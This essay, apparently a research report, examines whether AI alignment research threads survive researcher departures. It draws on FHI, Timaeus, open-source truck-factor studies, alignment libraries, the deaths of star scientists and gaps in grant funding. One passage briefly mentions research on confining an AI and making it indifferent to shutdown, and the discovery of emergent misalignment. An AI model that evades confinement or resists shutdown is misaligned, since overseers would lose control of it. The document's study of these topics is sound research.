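| Automation and jobs | Continued in other Oxford programmes |
| Shared risks in insurance models | Passed to a collaboration with another Oxford institute |
| Copying brains into software | Continued by researchers elsewhere |
| Ethics of human enhancement | Lost priority around 2010, though some work continued |
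| Moral status of digital minds | Robert Long, who led the programme, now runs Eleos AI, a nonprofit on the same subject |
| Technical AI alignment | Sandberg names no successor |

Of the research lines at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), AI governance did best, and it left three years before the institute closed. It had become FHI's largest team, with a leader, a published agenda and a reason to move outside the faculty's rules. FHI was also supposed to work this way. Its staff looked for neglected topics, showed that progress was possible and hoped to hand them to others, so a research line leaving FHI was often a success.

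FHI's technical alignment research was more scattered. Its researchers studied how to confine an AI that only answers questions, how to make an AI indifferent to being switched off, and how to learn values from human behaviour. Several, including Jan Leike, stayed in the field. Owain Evans now runs a research group, Truthful AI, which discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. That research is very different from Evans's work at FHI on learning values.

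Even before the freeze, most people who joined FHI couldn't expect to stay. It hired on contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg guesses that about 30% of staff got an offer to extend. He defends the short contracts as a way to take a chance on unusual people, since the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. They probably did help FHI find good researchers. But someone who spends a year learning a subject and then has one or two years left will struggle to keep the work going, unless a permanent colleague knows it too.

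### Singular learning theory before and after Timaeus

Singular learning theory is older than any of the alignment groups that have worked on it. The Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe developed it to explain how models learn when many settings of their parameters produce the same behaviour, as happens in neural networks. Ordinary statistical theory measures a model's complexity by counting its parameters, which doesn't work well in that situation.

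Watanabe's theory compares possible solutions by a quantity called free energy, which is approximately

F = nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average error, and λ measures how complex the solution effectively is. A lower value of the formula is better. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.11 and a complexity of 10, while a more accurate one has an error of 0.10 and a complexity of 30. The simple solution has the lower value until n reaches about 20,000, after which the accurate one does. A model may therefore switch abruptly from one solution to another as it trains on more data. If researchers could detect such switches, they might be able to catch a dangerous one during training.

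The theory describes an idealised learner that considers every possible set of parameter values, whereas companies train networks by adjusting a single set in small steps. The main uncertainty is whether the results carry over. Daniel Murfet and others had worked on the mathematics at the University of Melbourne, and in 2023 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues raised small grants to apply it to alignment, then founded Timaeus. They then estimated λ while training small language models and found that the models learned in distinct stages, some of which matched visible changes in their abilities. These findings are encouraging, but the method is still far from a warning system.

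When Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute in Resolution in 2026, its founders said they had already applied the theory to models with billions of parameters. They had practical reasons to want a larger organization. According to Resolution, no theory nonprofit had yet changed how companies train their most advanced models, and doing so would take more engineers and computing power than a small group could afford. Companies might also refuse to share unreleased models with groups that couldn't protect them. Resolution's founders also hope to work on the kind of explanations ARC pursues, internally or with partners, so two of these five lines of research may eventually be combined.

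Murfet and Hoogland took their work on singular learning theory with them when they moved. Their move is little evidence of whether the theory could survive without them. Watanabe's mathematics certainly could, because statisticians would go on using it, but its application to alignment still depends on a fairly small group.

### Do homes preserve research, or does promising research attract homes?

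Timaeus is the clearest case of a line of research that attracted institutional support. Its founders first got small grants, then an organisation and then a place in a much larger one, at least partly because funders and colleagues liked the results. The funders of singular learning theory were trying to pick work that would last, so comparing Timaeus with an abandoned one-person project doesn't by itself show that organisations keep research alive.

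Research threads hosted by organisations can survive much more often than independent ones even if hosting has no effect, because organisations may select the more promising threads. In a hypothetical set of 100 threads, 40 are promising and 60 are weak. Over five years, 70% of the promising threads and 20% of the weak ones survive, whether or not an organisation hosts them. If organisations take on 30 promising threads and 10 weak ones, 23 of those 40 survive (58%), compared with 17 of the 60 independent threads (28%). Selection accounts for the whole gap of about 30 percentage points.

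The same problem affects the sample from the 2023 inventory, in which one-person entries fared worst. The bias could occasionally run the other way, because a confident researcher with a good idea may prefer to stay independent, but overall it probably makes institutional homes look more protective than they are.

The five histories don't solve this, but they differ in what changed and in whether the research or the home came first.

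| Organisation | What changed | Which came first | Outcome for the main line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | The founder left for about two years | The founder's ideas | Explanations continued, latent knowledge absorbed |
| CHAI | Students left | Both began in 2016 | Continued by newer students |
| Ought | Effort moved to a product | The research question | Absorbed |
| FHI | The host stopped hiring, then closed | The institute | Governance moved out, technical work scattered |
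| Timaeus | The host merged into a larger one | The theory | Carried along by its authors |

FHI comes closest to a natural experiment because Oxford's hiring freeze hit promising and weak research lines alike, whereas MIRI's leaders had lost confidence in agent foundations when they ended that team. If most of FHI's lines had stopped soon after the freeze while similar ones at other universities continued, that would have been good evidence that hosts matter. Several of FHI's lines did survive, but they weren't a random selection. The governance team was large and well known enough to set up on its own, which a single postdoctoral researcher with an unfinished idea could hardly have done.

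A better study would borrow Thomas-Walters's idea for fellowships and compare research proposals that narrowly won a host with those that narrowly missed one. Funders could check three and five years after that decision whether anyone was still working on each question. They should count from the decision because a thread has to survive for a while before anyone offers to host it, and the host shouldn't get credit for that earlier survival. Proposals that won a host should stay in the hosted group even if the host later dropped them, because hosts sometimes lose interest and the comparison should reflect that. The people classifying the outcomes shouldn't know which group a thread belonged to.

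Finding enough cases would be difficult. If 50% of the hosted threads and 30% of the others survived, a study would need about 90 threads in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. As with the fellowships, reaching that number would mean pooling records from several organisations.

Until someone does this, the five cases can disprove some simple claims but can't show how often each outcome happens. ARC shows that a small group doesn't have to stop when its founder leaves, and Ought shows that keeping the staff together doesn't always keep their research going. All five organisations also lasted long enough to leave a record. A two-person group that lost its founder after six months would probably never have made the list, and a departure may do the most damage to groups like that.

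## Evidence from software projects and other sciences

Software and biomedicine have much larger records of departures than alignment research does. Open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse, have a dated log of every change and who made it, so researchers can check what happened to hundreds of projects after their main developers left.

### The truck factor

A project's truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave it without anyone who knows most of it. The name comes from a joke about how many developers a truck would have to hit before a project was in serious trouble. People worried about this before the term existed. In 1994 someone posted a fake death notice for Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, to the Python mailing list. The writer had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was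 that it depended on van Rossum.

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimate the number from a project's log. They first score how well each developer knows each file:

Authorship = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number that everyone else has made. Developers count as authors of a file if they score at least 3.293 and more than three quarters of the top score for that file, so a file can have several authors.

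The algorithm then removes the author with the most files and checks how many files still have an author. It repeats this until more than half the files have none. The number of people removed is the truck factor.

Suppose one developer is the sole author of six of a project's ten files, and four other people are the sole authors of one each. Removing the first developer leaves six files without an author, which is more than half, so the truck factor is 1. If that developer had written only five of the ten, removing them would leave exactly half without an author, so the algorithm would have to remove a second person, and the truck factor would be 2.

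Avelino's team ran the algorithm on 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The truck factor was 1 for 34% of them and 2 for another 31%. The highest was 57, for the Linux operating system. The team then surveyed the projects' developers. In 84% of the clear answers, the developers at least partly agreed that the algorithm had found the main authors. Only 53% at least partly agreed that losing those people would put the project in trouble, and most of those who disagreed said that somebody else could take over.

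The score lags behind changes of maintainer. Suppose the creator of a file makes ten changes to it and then leaves. The formula doesn't count a successor as an author until they have made nine changes, and it still counts the creator as one until the successor has made 26. Several developers complained that the algorithm had named people who had stopped contributing long before. The result also depends on which files are included. Homebrew, a program for installing other software, has a truck factor of 250 with the thousands of short installation recipes that volunteers have sent in, and 2 without them.

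A developer who submits code that an AI model wrote may not understand it, so a project could appear to have three experts when it has one or none. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines how AI-generated code affects truck factor estimates.

Avelino's team asked developers what would reduce the harm of losing a main author, and they mentioned documentation most often, in 36 answers. Naur would have been sceptical, because he thought documentation could never replace the people who understood a program. One project that had already lost its only main author survived with the help of good documentation and of people ready to explain the rules to newcomers. Having people explain the rules is closer to what Naur recommended.

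### Projects that lost all their key developers

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, used the algorithm to study what happens after such a loss. They started with the 500 most popular GitHub projects in each of six programming languages and kept 1,932 with at least two years of usable history. They defined key developers as the members of the truck factor group, and counted a developer as having left if their last change came at least a year before the project's most recent one. They counted a project as having survived if at least one new person became a key developer after all its key developers had left.

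Of the 1,932 projects, 315 (16%) lost all their key developers at least once, and 128 of those (41%) survived. Two thirds of the losses were in projects with a truck factor of 1. In 86% of the surviving projects, one new person was enough to keep the project going.

Of the surviving projects, 64% found a successor in the first year, 23% in the second and 12% later. That first-year group was about 26% of all 315 projects. Of those still without a successor, about 13% found one in the second year and 6% in the third. The later figures are a little low because some projects had lost their developers too recently for three years to have passed, but the chance of finding a successor seems to fall by about half each year. If research threads behave similarly, a funder who wants to save one should act within months of the departure.

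Of the surviving projects, 52% relied only on people who had contributed before the loss, 41% relied only on newcomers, and the rest relied on both. The researchers emailed the new key developers, and 33 replied. Seventeen had stepped in because they used the software themselves. When asked what had helped, 12 mentioned friendly and active owners or members, more than mentioned any technical factor. The most common obstacle was lack of time. The next most common, mentioned by five people, was lack of permission to change the official copy, sometimes because everyone who could grant it had left.

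The 41% survival rate is probably a little high. The researchers removed 53 repositories that owners had labelled unmaintained or that weren't really software. Even if all 53 had lost their developers and never recovered, the survival rate would still be 35%.

Some of the departures were only long breaks. When Avelino and colleagues tested their one-year rule, they found that 18% of key developers had at some point gone more than a year between changes and then come back. *Myth* (2024), whose title dismisses the loss of core developers as a critical problem, cites a smaller study of 18 projects in which 45% of core developers stopped for at least a year, and those who abandoned a project had a 35–55% chance of returning. Likewise, a researcher who hasn't posted on a thread for a year may only be busy with something else.

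Software has a large advantage over research because its users need it to keep working. A company that depends on an abandoned program has to repair or replace it. Hardly anyone depends on an unfinished alignment agenda in that way, and a researcher who finds it stalled can work on something else. Most alignment threads also have far fewer readers than a popular GitHub project has users.

For those reasons, 41% is better treated as an optimistic figure for research threads. In the earlier five-year illustration, a thread with one maintainer had an 18% chance of still having that maintainer. If 41% of the threads that lost their maintainer found a successor, the chance that somebody was maintaining a thread would rise to about 52%. At half that rate, it would be about 35%. Successors would maintain about two-thirds of the maintained threads in the first case and about half in the second.

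### Three alignment libraries

Some alignment work is itself open-source software. Three libraries, collections of code that other researchers build on, have had quite different histories.

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022. The library lets researchers load a language model and record and change its internal activity while it runs. Nanda had left Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research and was frustrated by the poor tools available outside companies. By June 2024 Joseph Bloom was maintaining the library, according to a copy of its front page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. A year later the maintainer was Bryce Meyer, and by June 2026 Meyer shared the job with Jonah Larson.

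Bloom also started SAELens, which trains and analyses sparse autoencoders. Its first release was plainly one person's research code. In PyPI's *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, Bloom wrote of the automatic tests, "I have no idea whether they are currently working!" David Chanin soon joined as a second maintainer, and by early 2026 SourcePulse's *SAELens by decoderesearch* listed four people. Bloom was still one of them, so the founder had added maintainers rather than handed the project over.

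OpenAI released the third library, Safety Gym, in November 2019. Its simulated robots have to reach a target or push a box while avoiding hazards, and it measures how many accidents they have while learning. Joshua Achiam, Alex Ray and Dario Amodei wrote in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) that they wanted to use it to study how safe behaviour carries over to new situations, and invited people to apply for jobs working on such problems. OpenAI later archived the library with a notice to expect no updates. Ecosyste.ms' *Safety Gym* recorded 16 open requests and bug reports from users.

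| Library | Started by | Later maintainers | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Neel Nanda, 2022 | Bloom, then Meyer, then Meyer and Larson | Version 3, maintained in June 2026 |
| SAELens | Joseph Bloom | Bloom, with Chanin, Curt Tigges and Anthony Duong | Version 6, in use in April 2026 |
| Safety Gym | Three researchers at OpenAI, 2019 | None listed | Still archived in March 2026 |

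Naur considered a program alive if someone could respond intelligently to requests for changes. TransformerLens easily meets this test. Version 3 has a new model-loading system that works with more than 9,000 models, and the maintainers have written a guide to switching from the old one. In version 2, they had moved the library's sparse autoencoder functions to SAELens, which would have been hard to do without understanding the program's design.

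Safety Gym failed the same test when software it depended on changed. It used another OpenAI package, mujoco-py, to control the physics simulator. That package received no updates after 2021, which made Safety Gym increasingly awkward to install. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how a group at Peking University rebuilt it without mujoco-py. The group kept the three original robots, added new ones, and included 16 learning algorithms for comparison. They credited Safety Gym as their inspiration but didn't mention any help from OpenAI. The new version has needed or received less attention than the other two libraries. When Ecosyste.ms last checked the repository, in May 2025, the most recent change was from February (Ecosyste.ms, *Safety-Gymnasium*).

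OpenAI chose to stop work on Safety Gym, and others have continued it. The decision had little to do with people leaving the company. Achiam was still at OpenAI in 2026, and OpenAI could have paid someone to update the code. By then much of the field's attention had moved from simulated robots to language models, so the company may have had no use for it.

The independent libraries did better partly because their users were researchers who needed them every week, as with the surviving GitHub projects. Both libraries also moved from their founder's personal GitHub account to an organisation's account. The move takes a few minutes and lets several people approve changes, which removes the obstacle that five of the new maintainers in the GitHub survey had faced.

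Nobody appears to have published truck factors for these libraries, although their logs are public. A library with four named maintainers may have a truck factor below four, since one of them may have written most of the files. Calculating the number would take an afternoon, and funders who support such tools could reasonably ask for it each year.

Maintaining a library also doesn't guarantee that the research it was built for will continue. Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized sparse autoencoders in 2025, while the maintainers of SAELens kept releasing new versions for other users. Researchers can also stop using a tool but keep working on the question they used it to study.

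### How long scientists keep publishing

Other sciences have long publication records, so researchers can follow everyone who started publishing in a given year without a survey. *Gender differences in scientific careers* (2021) tracked several cohorts this way. Of 137,715 men who began publishing in 2000, 120,366 (87%) were still active after five years and 114,753 (83%) after six. Of the men still active after five years, 4.7% stopped in the following year, compared with 5.2% of the women.

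The men stopped at an average rate of 2.7% a year in the first five years, so they were leaving faster in the sixth. Alignment probably has the opposite pattern, with people leaving fastest when their first grant ends. Doctoral programmes may explain the difference, since they keep most new scientists in place for several years, whereas an alignment fellowship lasts a few months. The result also depends on how a career is defined, because including everyone who published even one paper would show far more early departures.

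Younger cohorts left at higher rates than older ones. The study suggests this may reflect a growing temporary workforce in science. Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh reported that growth in 2018 after measuring how quickly cohorts of authors leave their fields. Most alignment researchers hold temporary positions, so the recent cohorts are the better comparison for them.

The 87% can't be compared directly with the 78% that MATS reported for its alumni, because the 87% includes anyone who still publishes on any scientific subject. A chemist who moved into climate modelling would count as staying. The method would work for alignment if it covered forum posts as well as papers.

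### When a leading scientist dies

None of these figures measures how a departure affects the work left behind. Resignations are poor evidence of this effect because failing work often prompts them. An early death is a better natural experiment because its timing is seldom related to the state of the research.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) applied this idea to the life sciences. They identified 12,935 elite scientists by their funding, citations, patents and honours, of whom 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. The median age of those 452 was 61.

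The researchers defined each subfield by starting with a paper that the star had published as last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory, in the five years before death. An algorithm then found other articles on the same topic by comparing titles, abstracts and keywords. It ignored citations and co-authorship, so it could include work by people who had never met the star or read their work. This gave 3,076 subfields, typically with about 58 articles each by the time the star died. The researchers matched them with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars had lived, and compared how output changed in the two groups.

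After a star's death, articles by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the matched subfields, while articles by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the articles beforehand, so in a subfield with 100 articles a year, their output would fall from 11 to about 9 and other people's would rise from 89 to about 97. Output in the whole subfield rose by an estimated 5% or so, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. These counts exclude the star's own papers.

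Both effects grew over time, so they weren't just a brief disruption. The fall among collaborators fits earlier research by two of the same authors and a colleague, which found that a star scientist's co-authors produced less after the star died, particularly those working on the most similar topics.

The researchers checked whether the deaths were unrelated to the state of the research. Output in the two groups of subfields had followed the same trend until the star died, which suggests that the affected subfields weren't already in trouble. About half of the stars died after a long illness, and a scientist who knows they are dying can choose successors and pass on projects. But the main results also held for the 185 who died suddenly.

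Researchers who resign, unlike those who die, can still help others continue their work. Demski taught newcomers after leaving MIRI, and Irving kept working on debate with former colleagues at DeepMind. The fall among a dead star's collaborators is therefore probably larger than the fall after an ordinary resignation, at least when the person who leaves is willing to help. Someone who joins a secretive company and stops replying would be closer to the biomedical cases.

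### Outsiders who take over the question

The rise in work by non-collaborators is a serious objection to treating every loss of a leader as harm. The number of their articles that later ranked in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't rise. Most of the growth came from people outside the subfield, who worked on its central topics.

Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure in that person's own field. They found little sign that the stars had used control over grants or journals to keep people out. After a star died, though, the star's close collaborators could sometimes use such control to exclude outsiders. Fewer outsiders entered when those collaborators held influential positions, and there were signs that fewer also entered subfields where everyone worked closely together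 or used the same few techniques.

However, the newcomers seldom built on earlier work in the subfield. The number of articles citing none of it rose by about 14%, while the number citing some didn't increase. Research on the question continued, perhaps by people better suited to it, but much of the new work didn't continue the old thread. Counting all activity on a topic would therefore show much more growth after the star's death than counting only work that used the earlier results.

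That is a loss if the star had good unpublished reasons for avoiding certain approaches, because the newcomers will have to rediscover those reasons. But if the star's own approach had little left to offer, a fresh start saves time. Alignment researchers have usually worried about the loss, and the biomedical results are a good reason to take the possible benefit more seriously. High citation counts suggest that other scientists found the newcomers' work useful, though they don't prove that the newcomers were right.

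Alignment has far fewer people who could step in. American medical schools employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, many of whom had laboratories and skills they could use on a neighbouring topic. The whole AI safety field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, and only a small fraction of those could take up agent foundations or singular learning theory. The researchers themselves warn against applying their findings to sciences with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. Much of alignment theory is also done by very small teams.

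On the other hand, publishing on a forum doesn't require a laboratory or a grant committee's approval, so if respect for a famous researcher is what keeps people away from an agenda, they could arrive quickly once that person leaves. A resignation might not have this effect, because the researcher is still around and may still comment. One could check this by counting posts from first-time authors on an agenda before and after its leader left, and comparing them with posts on similar agendas whose leaders stayed.

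The results are probably most relevant to large experimental topics, such as activation engineering, where many people have the necessary skills and access to open models. For a mathematical agenda that only two people understand, the 20.7% fall among collaborators may be the more useful figure, provided there are any collaborators.

### Gaps in funding

Most independent alignment researchers are more likely to lose a grant than to die early. But lost grants, like resignations, mostly hit weaker projects, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the loss from the project's existing weakness. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* by studying only grants that funders eventually renewed.

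Researchers studied the R01, the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health. It lasts four or five years, after which the head of the laboratory can apply to renew it. Between 2005 and 2018, more than 20% of successful renewals arrived over 30 days late. The researchers used university payment records to find out who worked in each laboratory, and tax records to see what happened to them. They then compared people whose laboratory had a funding gap with people whose laboratory had none.

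In laboratories with only one R01, a funding gap made staff 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of almost 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. The increase was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, while faculty showed no effect. About half of the people pushed out of American jobs had apparently left the country, and most of them went on to publish less. Those who stayed in American jobs earned about 20% less than colleagues without a gap.

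Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. By then people had already started looking for other work. One laboratory head told the researchers about a technician who had found a new job by the time the money came through. Laboratories with several R01 grants showed no effect, which suggests that a second grant can support everyone during a gap.

An independent alignment researcher on a six-month grant is much more exposed to funding gaps than a postdoctoral researcher on an R01. Six-month grants require nine renewals over five years. If one in five renewals came more than a month late, as with the R01, and the delays were independent, the chance of at least one gap would be 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. With yearly grants, which require four renewals, it would be 59%. A five-year grant would not need renewal until the end.

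The damage from each gap is harder to predict. Most of the biomedical staff stayed in the workforce through a gap, even in laboratories with a single grant. Alignment researchers often have savings, or have programming skills that would get them a well-paid job, so they are less likely to end up unemployed or on lower pay. But having that option also makes it easier to leave research, and a company that hires someone during a gap may keep them after the grant arrives. Alignment researchers also have no university to lend them a month's salary. Gaps could therefore affect research threads more than they do in biomedicine, even if they affect people's incomes less.

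Funders could remove much of this risk cheaply. The Long-Term Future Fund paid Logan Smith $40,000 for six months, and at that rate two months of bridging money would cost about $13,000. Funders could also decide on renewals a few months before the current grant runs out, at no extra cost. Researchers who are turned down would then have time to find someone to take over their work.
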